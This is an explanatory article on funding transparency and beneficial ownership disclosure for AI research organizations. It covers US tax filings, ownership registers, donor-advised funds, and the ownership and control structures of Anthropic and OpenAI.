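# Funding transparency and beneficial ownership disclosure for AI research organizations

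## Who pays for AI research and what the public can see

Artificial intelligence (AI) research covers building AI systems, testing them and studying their effects on society. Companies pay for most of it, and governments and a small number of wealthy donors pay for much of the rest. Funding transparency means telling outsiders where that money came from. Beneficial ownership disclosure means telling them which individuals ultimately own or control an organization, even if they do so through companies or trusts. Medicine and election campaigns have detailed rules about funding, and banks have long had to ask their business customers about ownership. AI research has few rules of its own on funding or ownership, so what the public can learn about a laboratory or policy institute depends mainly on its legal form and what it chooses to disclose.

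Several kinds of organization do AI research and related policy work. AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train the largest models and run most of the experiments on them. Safety nonprofits look for ways to keep these systems from causing harm. Outside evaluators test companies' models or review their safety practices. One example is METR, a California nonprofit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks. University centers train researchers and publish in journals, think tanks write policy papers, and advocacy groups press legislators for or against particular laws. One organization may have several roles. The Future of Life Institute, for example, makes grants, publishes policy papers and campaigns.

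Donors once played a larger part in the field than they do today. *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) reports that OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and took in about $137 million in donations over its first four years, roughly a third from Elon Musk. In 2019 it restructured so that investors could put in money for a capped return. Training costs were about to exceed what donors would give. OpenAI spent $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million on the model that was its latest in early 2025.

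Funding takes five main forms. Equity is a share of a company, which investors buy hoping for profit and sometimes a say in how the company is run. A grant pays for a stated purpose and gives the funder no shares. Gifts usually carry fewer conditions than grants and can be very large. Stephen Schwarzman, head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $350 million in 2018 to set up a college of computing. In commissioned work, a client pays a fee for a test or a report. In-kind support is help other than cash, such as computing credits, free model access, data or office space.

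Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, both makes grants and owns part of an AI company. In 2024 it took a stake in Anthropic, with the stated goal of maintaining the company's ethical commitments. One of its grantees is EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab with a yearly budget under $3 million. EleutherAI has also received grants from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and from two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI. Its head, Stella Biderman, turned down an investor who promised to raise $100 million if the lab gave up its charity status, and she argues that the field needs experts with no financial stake in the technology's commercial success. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's account does not suggest that any funder steered EleutherAI's work. But although the lab owns no part of Anthropic, it has an indirect financial interest in the company because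 Omidyar Network funds it.

### Paying, owning and deciding

Who pays for a research group, who owns it and who decides what it does are separate questions, but discussions of "who is behind" a group often treat them as one. Suppose a company called Larkfield tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI developer pays its fees, and a venture fund owns 80% of its shares. A trust holds one special share that lets its trustees appoint most of the directors, who approve every report before it goes out. This gives the trust control over Larkfield's work, but a reader who saw only the list of clients would miss the trust, and one who saw only the list of shareholders might think the fund was in charge.

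A charity has no shareholders, so nobody owns it. Its board makes the decisions, but donors without a board seat can still have considerable influence, because whoever supplies most of the budget can end the work by not renewing their funding. This matters in AI safety, where a few donors supply much of the philanthropic money.

Any of these answers may be another organization. Larkfield's venture fund has its own investors, and someone wrote the trust's terms. A look-through rule requires whoever reports to trace money or shares through such intermediaries to the original source. Some countries keep registers of beneficial owners for this purpose.

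### Conflict of interest, bias and misconduct

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as money, that could improperly influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. This follows the definition that a US Institute of Medicine committee adopted in 2009, set out in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. The primary interest is whatever the professional owes to others, which for a researcher is the integrity of the research. Secondary interests also include promotion, recognition and favors to friends, and the committee regarded most secondary interests as legitimate within limits. It explained that policies concentrate on money because money is easier to measure and therefore easier to regulate fairly, even though it isn't necessarily more corrupting than the wish for fame.

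Bias differs from a conflict of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* describes bias as an inclination to favor certain viewpoints or readings of the evidence, and a person can have it with no money at stake. A researcher who has argued for ten years that AI is dangerous, or that it is harmless, has a reason to favor evidence that agrees. A researcher who takes a company's money can still judge its product fairly, but has a conflict of interest regardless, because the term describes the situation and doesn't imply that the person is biased.

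Research misconduct is narrower and much more serious than a conflict of interest or bias. For federally funded health research in the United States, it means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and the Office of Research Integrity (2025) stresses that it excludes honest error and differences of opinion. An academic who has a grant from an AI company and publishes a paper favorable to that company has a conflict of interest and may or may not be biased. It is misconduct only if the academic made up, altered or copied the results. Hiding the grant could break a journal's or university's disclosure policy without meeting this definition.

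People who are told they have a conflict of interest often reply that others should judge the work and ignore the money. The National Academies committee gave several answers. Outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be intrusive. Many people who rely on professional work cannot assess it themselves, and those who can may do so only after the harm is done. Many research decisions also have plausible reasons for more than one choice. These answers apply to some AI research better than to others. If a paper comes with its code and data, a skeptic can rerun the experiment, so the objection has some force. The objection is weaker for a test of an unreleased model, because hardly anyone outside the company and its evaluator can repeat the test.

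### What each legal form must publish

No single US register contains the answers to the three questions. The duty to publish comes from securities law for companies and from tax law for nonprofits, and legislators did not write either body of law with research funding in mind.

| Legal form | What the public can get | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | State incorporation record; often a short notice of capital raised | Accounts, most shareholders, payments to researchers |
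| Listed company | Audited accounts, annual and quarterly reports, holders of more than 5% of voting shares | Any full list of the researchers and groups it pays |
| Public benefit corporation | The same as for other private or listed companies | Its report to shareholders on its public purpose, unless it chooses to publish |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Form 990: income, spending, senior pay, larger grants made | Donors' names |
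| Private foundation | Form 990-PF: its contributors and its grantees | Where its contributors got the money |
| 501(c)(4) social welfare group | Form 990, with the amounts of large contributions | Donors' names, which the tax authority does not routinely receive either |
| Donor-advised fund | No return of its own; the sponsoring charity's Form 990 | Which account, and so which donor, stood behind a grant |
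| University | Form 990 if private; public-records requests if state-run; large foreign gifts and contracts | Most domestic donors' names |

Private companies have to disclose the least. One that sells shares to private investors usually files a Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The form lists the company's executives and directors and the amount raised, but not the investors. A company that lists its shares on an exchange has to publish far more, including its finances, main business risks and largest shareholders, but securities law does not generally require it to list the academics, evaluators or think tanks it pays.

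A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with stockholders' returns. This legal form adds little openness to the public, though the name suggests otherwise. Delaware, where many AI companies incorporate, requires these corporations to report to their stockholders on that purpose at least every two years.

### Form 990 and its donor schedule

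Most sizable tax-exempt organizations file Form 990 each year with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An attachment called Schedule B lists contributors. The general threshold in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) is $5,000 in a year, but many charities with broad public support list only donors who gave at least $5,000 and more than 2% of the year's contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity with $700,000 in contributions does not list a donor who gave $11,000, because that is below the 2% cut-off of $14,000. A charity that receives $50 million can omit everyone who gave $1 million or less, in which case even the IRS does not learn those names from the return.

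Charities with 501(c)(3) status must give the IRS the names and addresses of the donors they list. Social welfare groups with 501(c)(4) status, which may do far more political work, had to do the same until May 2020. Since then they have reported only the amounts, though they must keep the names on file in case of an examination (Inside Political Law, *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits*, 2020). The Buckeye Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Ohio, challenged the requirement for charities under the First Amendment, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in late November 2026 (Brunson, *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure*, 2026).

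The public sees much less than the IRS does, because a charity may remove contributors' names and addresses from the public copy of its filing. The amounts and the descriptions of noncash gifts stay in unless they would clearly identify the giver. A reader can therefore learn that one contributor gave a safety nonprofit $6 million without learning whether the contributor was a foundation, an AI company or an AI company's founder.

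Private foundations, which typically draw their money from one person, family or company, must name their contributors in the public copy of their return, Form 990-PF. The return also lists the grants the foundation made, so when a nonprofit's own return omits donors' names, researchers can search foundations' returns for grants to it. This search won't find gifts made directly by individuals or companies, because they don't file public lists of donations. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, contributors' names are also public if a charity included them in its original application for tax exemption.

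Two kinds of support that are common in AI research are not reported on Schedule B, the IRS donor schedule. The first is payment for commissioned work, because IRS instructions do not count fees for services as contributions. A small nonprofit evaluator that receives a $2 million grant from an AI company must name the company to the IRS. If the company instead pays $2 million for a set of tests, the evaluator records the money as service revenue and does not list the company on the schedule.

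The other is in-kind support. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* counts donated property as a contribution, but not donated services. Nonprofit Issues' *Record volunteer services on Form 990?* notes that the form also has no specific place for the value of free facilities. The IRS guidance does not mention computing credits or free access to a model. A lab that treats them as services could plausibly leave them out of its reported contributions, even where they are worth more to its research than its cash grants.

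Tax returns also become public long after the gifts they cover. A return is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the accounting year ends, and the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* describes an automatic six-month extension. A charity that uses the calendar year and receives a gift in January 2025 can therefore file as late as mid-November 2026, some 22 months later, and the IRS needs more time to process and post the return. Anyone may ask the charity for a copy sooner, and it must provide returns from the past three years, according to the Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure Requirements for Foundations*. Even so, the return comes too late to help readers of a policy paper published a few weeks before a vote.

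### Donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, the sponsoring organization, from which a donor recommends grants. According to the IRS, once the donor has paid in, the sponsor has legal control of the money and the donor can only advise on its use. For example, an AI executive might give a sponsor $20 million in shares and then recommend a grant to a policy institute, which the sponsor approves and pays. The institute records the sponsor as its contributor, and the sponsor's return lists the institute as a grantee without connecting it to the executive's account. Even a complete, unredacted donor list from the institute would name the sponsor, not the executive.

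Donor-advised funds held $326.45 billion in assets and made $64.89 billion in grants in 2024, according to TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context*, which takes the figures from *The annual DAF report 2025* by Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues (2025). These totals cover all causes, and AI can be only a small part of them. The average account held about $92,000, so most holders are unlikely to have much hidden influence. Many people use the accounts to take a tax deduction in one year and choose charities later.

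There is some evidence that donor-advised funds give disproportionately to politically active charities. The accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf and the researcher Helen Flannery, whose work TaxProf Blog excerpts, found that nearly 6% of payments from donor-advised funds went to charities that lobby or have related groups involved in political campaigns, compared with 3.6% from other sources. Flannery also found that sponsors with more money from private foundations gave more to political organizations, and suggested that some foundations may use donor-advised funds to avoid naming their grantees. This correlation across sponsors would also appear if a few sponsors specialized in politically minded clients.

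Fiscal sponsorship hides money in a similar way. An existing charity takes in funds for a project that has no tax-exempt status of its own, which suits a new research group of three or four people. The project files no Form 990, and the current form does not require the sponsor to describe the arrangement, according to CRI's *IRS to Revise Form 990 to Require Additional Information from Nonprofits*. In spring 2026 the Treasury announced plans to change this and to require clearer reporting of government grants and contracts. It was concerned that some organizations use sponsorship to obscure where funds come from, as Covington's *Treasury Announces IRS Plans to Revise Form 990* (2026) reports. The Treasury and the IRS intend to publish proposed rules and take public comments before deciding. In July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee took up bills on the disclosure of foreign funding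 for tax-exempt groups (Cohn, *House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills*, 2026).

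## Beneficial ownership and the registers that record it

A beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls an organization, while the legal owner is the person or company whose name is on the shares. If a lawyer holds 30% of an AI lab's shares for a client and must vote and sell them as the client directs, the lawyer is the legal owner and the client is the beneficial owner.

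Most registers count a person as a beneficial owner if they pass either an ownership test or a control test. The 2022 US reporting rule covered any individual who "exercises substantial control" over a company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it (quoted by the law firm Dorsey, 2022). Australia's financial-crime regulator, AUSTRAC, also uses a 25% test and a control test. Under the US rule, people with substantial control included senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. The trustees of Larkfield, the hypothetical testing company, fail the 25% test but pass the control test because they choose most of the directors.

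US securities law defines "beneficial owner" differently, as any person or company that has or shares the power to vote or sell a share. An asset manager that votes shares for millions of savers counts as a beneficial owner of those shares, although the savers get the profits. Anyone who beneficially owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares in this sense must report it, so the "beneficial owners" in a listed AI company's filings are often investment firms.

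### Counting a stake held through another company

Suppose Maria owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of an AI lab. Multiplying the two figures gives 24%, just under the usual 25% threshold. But Maria has most of the votes in the holding company and can decide how it votes all its shares in the lab, so some rules attribute the whole 40% to her. The 24% is her share of any dividends the lab pays and the holding company passes on, while the 40% is the share of the lab's shareholder votes she controls.

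US banks have to identify the owners of their business customers, and they commonly calculate indirect stakes by multiplying the percentages along the ownership chain. In Enterprise Bank's *Examples of Beneficial Ownership*, a person who owns half of a company that owns 70% of the customer has a 35% stake. The UK register instead attributes a company's whole stake to anyone with a majority of that company, so it can include people whom multiplication would leave out. The European Union's current directive similarly treats a stake of more than 25% as a sign of indirect ownership if a person controls the company that holds it. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 requires multiplying stakes along the chain but has a separate provision for people who control an intermediate company.

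The US rules on reviewing foreign investment use both methods. *Substantial interest*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a 25% threshold for a foreign investor's stake in a US business and a separate test for a foreign government's stake in that investor. A holder with at least half the votes in a company counts as having all of them, while smaller holdings are multiplied along the chain of ownership. In an example from the section, a government's indirect stake is only 36.75% because it passes through a 49% holding. The 2022 US reporting rule was less clear about a case like Maria's because it covered interests that a person "owns or controls", and one could argue that she controlled the full 40%.

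Attribution can miss people whom multiplication would catch. Someone with 45% of a holding company that owns 60% of a lab has a 27% stake by multiplication, which is over the threshold. Under the UK's majority rule, that person has no indirect stake unless they control the holding company in some other way.

### The US register and its exemptions

Governments set up ownership registers mainly to fight money laundering. A drug trafficker can form a company that does no real business and buy a house in its name, and police who search the property records will find only the company. Fraudsters also disguise who owns a company to get federal money they otherwise couldn't, according to GAO's *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes*. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the US Congress's auditor.)

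The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 as part of a defense bill, over President Trump's veto. From January 2024 the Act's reporting rule required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Law enforcement agencies could use the database, and banks could with a customer's consent, but it was never open to the public, including journalists and researchers.

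The Act also exempted 23 categories of organization, largely because other federal or state rules already covered them, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). These included charities and other tax-exempt groups, listed companies, and any company with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and more than $5 million in US revenue. Even at its widest, the register would have omitted a typical AI safety nonprofit and a large AI company. It would have covered some small for-profit evaluators and many of the shell companies through which a donor might give.

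Almost none of those companies has to report now. Federal courts blocked the rule for parts of late 2024 and early 2025. Within two weeks of the last nationwide court order lapsing, the Treasury announced it would not enforce the Act against US citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule exempted them in March 2025, and FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, puts the number of companies still covered at about 20,000. All are foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, and they do not have to name owners who are US persons.

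FinCEN also plans a one-time deletion of the data it has already collected about domestic companies and US persons. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies. It has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of them, and the public comment period on that request closed on November 30, 2026.

### The arguments over the US retreat

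The Treasury's main argument is cost. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) repeats the bureau's earlier estimate that initial reports would cost $21.7 billion in labor in the first year, or about $680 per company. Most of the companies were small and law-abiding, and the Treasury judged that their reports would not be very useful to investigators. Many owners also disliked having their personal details in a federal database. The National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, called the requirement "unconstitutional and invasive" in *Major Win for Main Street* (2025).

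The constitutional objection to the Corporate Transparency Act has had little success in court so far. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Act was within Congress's powers and did not on its face violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges in October 2026.

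The cost argument was stronger before companies started filing. The companies that filed the 15 million reports have already done most of the work. Deleting the reports won't recover that time, but it removes the risk that someone steals the data, which is one of FinCEN's stated reasons for deleting them. Future savings are still substantial. FinCEN had expected new companies' first reports to cost about $3.3 billion in later years, and updates to cost $2.3 billion.

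Prosecutors and anti-corruption groups say the exemption protects the companies that criminals use most. In the FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections*, the head of the National District Attorneys Association says the exemption has made it much harder to find the people behind US shell companies used by cartels and cyberscammers. The Treasury says foreign companies pose the greater risk, and its 2025 rule cites an international study in which most cases with shell companies involved a corporation in a foreign jurisdiction. But the study drew on cases from many countries, and a Delaware company is foreign to a French investigator, so the finding doesn't show that US companies are low-risk. The exemption also depends on where a company was formed, not who owns it, so a foreign official who forms a new Delaware company doesn't have to report, though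 they might have to if they registered a foreign company there.

The Treasury also points out that banks must still ask business customers about their owners. This helps only if the company opens an account at a US institution and investigators know which one. FinCEN has loosened these checks too, and since February 2026 banks have generally had to identify owners only when a customer first opens an account or when something later raises doubts.

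Neither side has good figures on how useful the reports were. FinCEN conceded in 2025 that it could not do a robust quantitative analysis, and the critics rely mainly on testimony and individual cases. The Treasury therefore had a dollar estimate of the burden but nothing comparable for the benefit. The Act allows an exemption only if the Treasury judges that the reports would not be "highly useful", and that judgment looks weakly supported.

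On October 27, 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules and stop the deletion of records, arguing that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the Act. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it was unclear whether the deletion had begun. Two local prosecutors have also sued to save the records, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*.

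### The international standard and Europe's registers

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for beneficial ownership transparency. Its Recommendation 24 requires countries to make sure that authorities can quickly get accurate, up-to-date information on who owns and controls companies. A country may use a register or an equally effective alternative, and any ownership threshold it uses to define a beneficial owner can be no higher than 25%. FATF does not require public access to this information.

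In 2024 FATF upgraded the United States from non-compliant to largely compliant on this recommendation (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). In its next evaluation, published on December 1, 2026, FATF lowered the grade to partially compliant. Pycraft, who quotes the report at length, says that FATF also rated the effectiveness of US ownership transparency as Low and gave the country three years to complete a list of actions, including ending the exemption for US persons. In the same report, FATF praised US financial intelligence and law enforcement, and said that authorities can identify owners in complex investigations but lack timely access to the information.

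The United Kingdom goes further than the standard. Since 2016 most UK companies have had to report their "people with significant control", and anyone can search the register online for free. The term covers anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence or control by other means. The register gives holdings in bands, such as "more than 25% but not more than 50%". For years the registrar published what companies sent in with little checking, and some entries were plainly false. The government began phasing in compulsory identity checks in November 2025.

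A 2018 European Union directive required member states to open their beneficial ownership registers to the general public. The EU Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, ruling on two cases from Luxembourg, one of them brought by the company Sovim. It held that letting anyone look up owners' personal details seriously interfered with their rights to privacy and data protection, and that the EU had not shown this to be strictly necessary. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and several other countries soon closed their registers to the public.

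The Court accepted that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive gave them and academics in the same field a right of access, and member states had until July 2026 to put it into national law. But the interest has to concern money laundering or related crimes. A reporter investigating bribery through shell companies should get access, but one who wants to know which AI executive owns or controls a policy institute's corporate donor might not.

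### Charities, trusts, funds and donors

Even a complete and public register would reveal little about an AI nonprofit. A charity has no shareholders, so nobody can meet an ownership test. In the UK, a charity that is also a company must still apply the tests to its members' votes. If its only members are three trustees, each has a third of the votes and appears on the register, but if there are five, each has 20% and none appears on that basis. EU rules call for senior managers to be listed when no owner can be found. US banks need to identify only one person at a nonprofit, someone with significant responsibility for running it. These disclosures add little to Form 990, which already lists a charity's directors and top officers.

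A purpose trust, such as the one that helps choose Anthropic's board, pursues an aim and has no individual beneficiaries. Larkfield's trustees would appear on the UK register, but a US bank might miss them because the rules it follows count a trustee as an owner only if the trust holds at least 25% of the equity (eCFR), and Larkfield could satisfy the control test by naming its chief executive. Even where trustees do appear, a register may not show what the trust's terms require of them or who can change those terms.

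Venture funds can conceal a conflict of interest more directly. Suppose a large AI developer supplied 30% of the money in the fund that owns 80% of Larkfield. The developer's indirect stake is 24%, which is below the threshold, even though it may also be Larkfield's client. Because the developer is a company, a register of natural persons would require tracing ownership through it to its own shareholders. If it were listed on a stock exchange and owned 30% of Larkfield directly, the US bank rules would not require anyone's name for that stake. The US reporting rule similarly limited disclosure by foreign funds, which had to name only the person with the most authority over strategy.

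Influence through donations is the hardest case for a beneficial ownership register, and the one that matters most for AI safety. A donor who gives a nonprofit $9 million of its $10 million budget can have great influence without ever issuing an instruction. Under a control test, the donor might count as a beneficial owner if the staff cleared major decisions with them first, but not if the staff had only learned to anticipate their priorities. A register also has no place to record the $9 million itself, so showing this kind of influence takes a list of donors and amounts.

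Ownership records become useful once an organization lists its funders. If a nonprofit reports $2 million from "Cedar Hill LLC", readers need a register to learn who owns the company. California already requires some LLCs that make political donations to name their members on a form. FinCEN's federal database could have identified the owners of most US companies to investigators, but not to the public. Since the 2025 exemption, a new LLC formed in the United States has not had to report its owners to FinCEN.

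## Who owns and who controls the AI companies

The largest AI companies were exempt from the US ownership register even when it covered the most companies, so most of what the public knows about their owners comes from disclosures required by securities law. A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one on October 26, 2026, and amended it in November.

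The filing distinguishes an economic interest, a claim on the company's value, from votes on shareholder questions and from the right to appoint directors. It also shows that suppliers and lenders can have leverage without owning shares.

The offering closed on November 20, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of that, and some existing shareholders received the rest. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately at the same price. The price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so buyers in the public offering got about 6% of the company.

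### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which only Class A trades on Nasdaq. Each Class A share has one vote and a full economic interest, but Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote.

Class N shares have the same economic rights but no votes, except where the law requires them. Their holders are mainly Anthropic's business partners, such as Amazon and Google. If a partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become voting Class A shares.

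Class F is a single share with no economic rights and 50.1% of the general vote, and issuing more stock cannot dilute its vote. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. A majority of the members decides how to vote it, so any four of the seven can control the outcome (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Without a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

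Class T is also a single share with no economic rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds it and uses it to elect most of the board. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which have no economic rights either and carry votes only on certain protections in the company's structure.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. At the IPO price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion, and the seven together own 9% of the company. Four founders with about 5% of the economic interest can therefore decide a shareholder vote. They could do so with much less, because a founder can give away 98% of these Class A shares and keep a say over Class F.

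| Holder | Class | Economic interest | General vote | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | N | 14.7% (projected) | Generally none | None |
| Google | N | 13.7% (projected) | Generally none | None |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | N | About 5% | Generally none | None |
| Seven co-founders, own shares | A | About 9% | Part of Class A's 49.9% | A minority say in three seats |
| All other holders | A and N | More than half | Rest of Class A's 49.9% | A minority say in three seats |
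| Founder LLC | F | None | 50.1% | Decides three of seven |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | None | None | Elects four of seven |
| Employees | E | None from this class | Certain matters only | None |

The Amazon and Google figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), which took them from the preliminary filing. That filing assumed a price of $74 and a smaller offering. Anthropic sold about 300 million more new shares than planned, so the final percentages are probably a little lower.

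### The board and the trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. Class F and Class A holders vote together on the other three, so the founders normally decide who fills them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of the three. Before the IPO, investors with preferred shares elected one director (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That seat is now subject to the founders' vote.

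Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's majority or comparing their sizes, because they concern different decisions. The founders can settle a shareholder resolution but cannot replace most of the directors, a power the trust holds. The trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, and its trustees do not approve model releases.

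The trust has five seats for people with no financial interest in Anthropic, and four trustees were in place when the company filed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though the founders helped choose the first trustees.

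The trust's security depends on who can override it. Before the IPO, a supermajority of investors could end it, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of a paper on AI company governance by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Needing the employees' support is a real obstacle, since thousands of them might refuse. But the employees work for the founders, and many own stock, so they are not disinterested in the way the trustees are supposed to be.

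Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report carried by KSL, says Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### Leverage without votes

Amazon and Google have almost no say in Anthropic's shareholder votes, but Anthropic relies on them to train and sell its models. In its May funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) described Amazon's cloud division as its primary cloud provider and training partner. It had recently agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom.

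Anthropic's computing commitments came to $895.4 billion by November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion per quarter. Cloud companies also bring in customers. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their online marketplaces, which bill the customer and pass on the money minus a fee. In its filing, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

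An investor without votes might still influence a company through its funding terms, as Google might with Anthropic. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depended on unspecified milestones, according to another Fortune article (2026). Exhibits to the registration statement later showed that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and missed a target, it could lose funding as well as sales, even if Google made no demands.

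This leverage has limits. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $200 billion at the IPO price, so Google would lose a lot if its pressure harmed Anthropic. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers, including SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI.

### What securities law added, and what it leaves out

Before the filing, outsiders had to piece together Anthropic's ownership from several sources. Its certificate of incorporation was public and showed which class of shares elected which directors. The trust agreement, the shareholders' voting agreement and the investors' rights agreement were private, so outsiders could only guess at how someone might dissolve the trust. Court documents showed that Google owned roughly 14% of the company, but the terms on which Amazon's loans would convert into shares were undisclosed. Anthropic's funding announcements named "significant investors"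 but didn't give the size of their stakes.

News of the founders' special share came from leaks. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it, and Reuters then obtained a draft of the filing. Anthropic had filed confidentially with the SEC on June 1, as the rules allow. The official version became public just over three weeks before trading began.

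In a registration statement, a company must disclose the shareholdings of its directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. It must also describe transactions above $120,000 in which any of these people, or a close relative, has a material interest. The company must disclose executive pay (Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025) and attach its most important contracts, although it can black out some terms. After listing, its directors and senior officers generally have two business days to report trades in its shares.

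The threshold applies to each class of voting shares separately, so it covers Founder LLC and the trust, which each own all of one class. It would not by itself require Anthropic to name a partner that holds 14% of the company in non-voting shares. Anthropic's filing did give projected holdings for Amazon and Google, but a large economic stake in a listed AI company may not always appear in its ownership table.

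The public usually cannot see smaller holdings. A 1% stake in Anthropic was worth $15 billion at the IPO price. Large investment managers must list their US shares every quarter, but people who invest their own money do not have to. If the director of an institute that evaluates AI models owned $2 million of Anthropic stock, the company's filings would not reveal it. The filings also name funds but not the people who invested in them.

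Disclosure rules also leave a gap around charitable giving. The founders pledged in the filing to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charitable causes, which would be worth roughly $110 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Some of this money could go to groups that study or criticize AI companies. Securities law does not require the founders to say which groups they will support. Directors and senior officers must report gifts of shares, but they do not have to name the recipients on the form.

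Voting power and financial interest can also belong to different parties here. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares that two charities hold, which makes him a beneficial owner of them under securities law.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has a simpler structure, but the public can see less of it. In October 2025 it converted its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Microsoft held about 27% after the restructuring but had no comparable power over the board.

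Much of the information about who owns and controls OpenAI is public only because it began as a charity. State attorneys general oversee charitable assets, and California's attorney general published the memorandum in which OpenAI accepted the conditions for its restructuring. Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Like other private companies, OpenAI does not have to disclose most of its shareholders and supply contracts.

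Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the separation between the two because these directors are partly supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals but worries that such directors will find the potential profits hard to ignore. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a stake in the company it oversees. The 26% stake adds to this concern because the foundation's money for charity depends on how well the company does.

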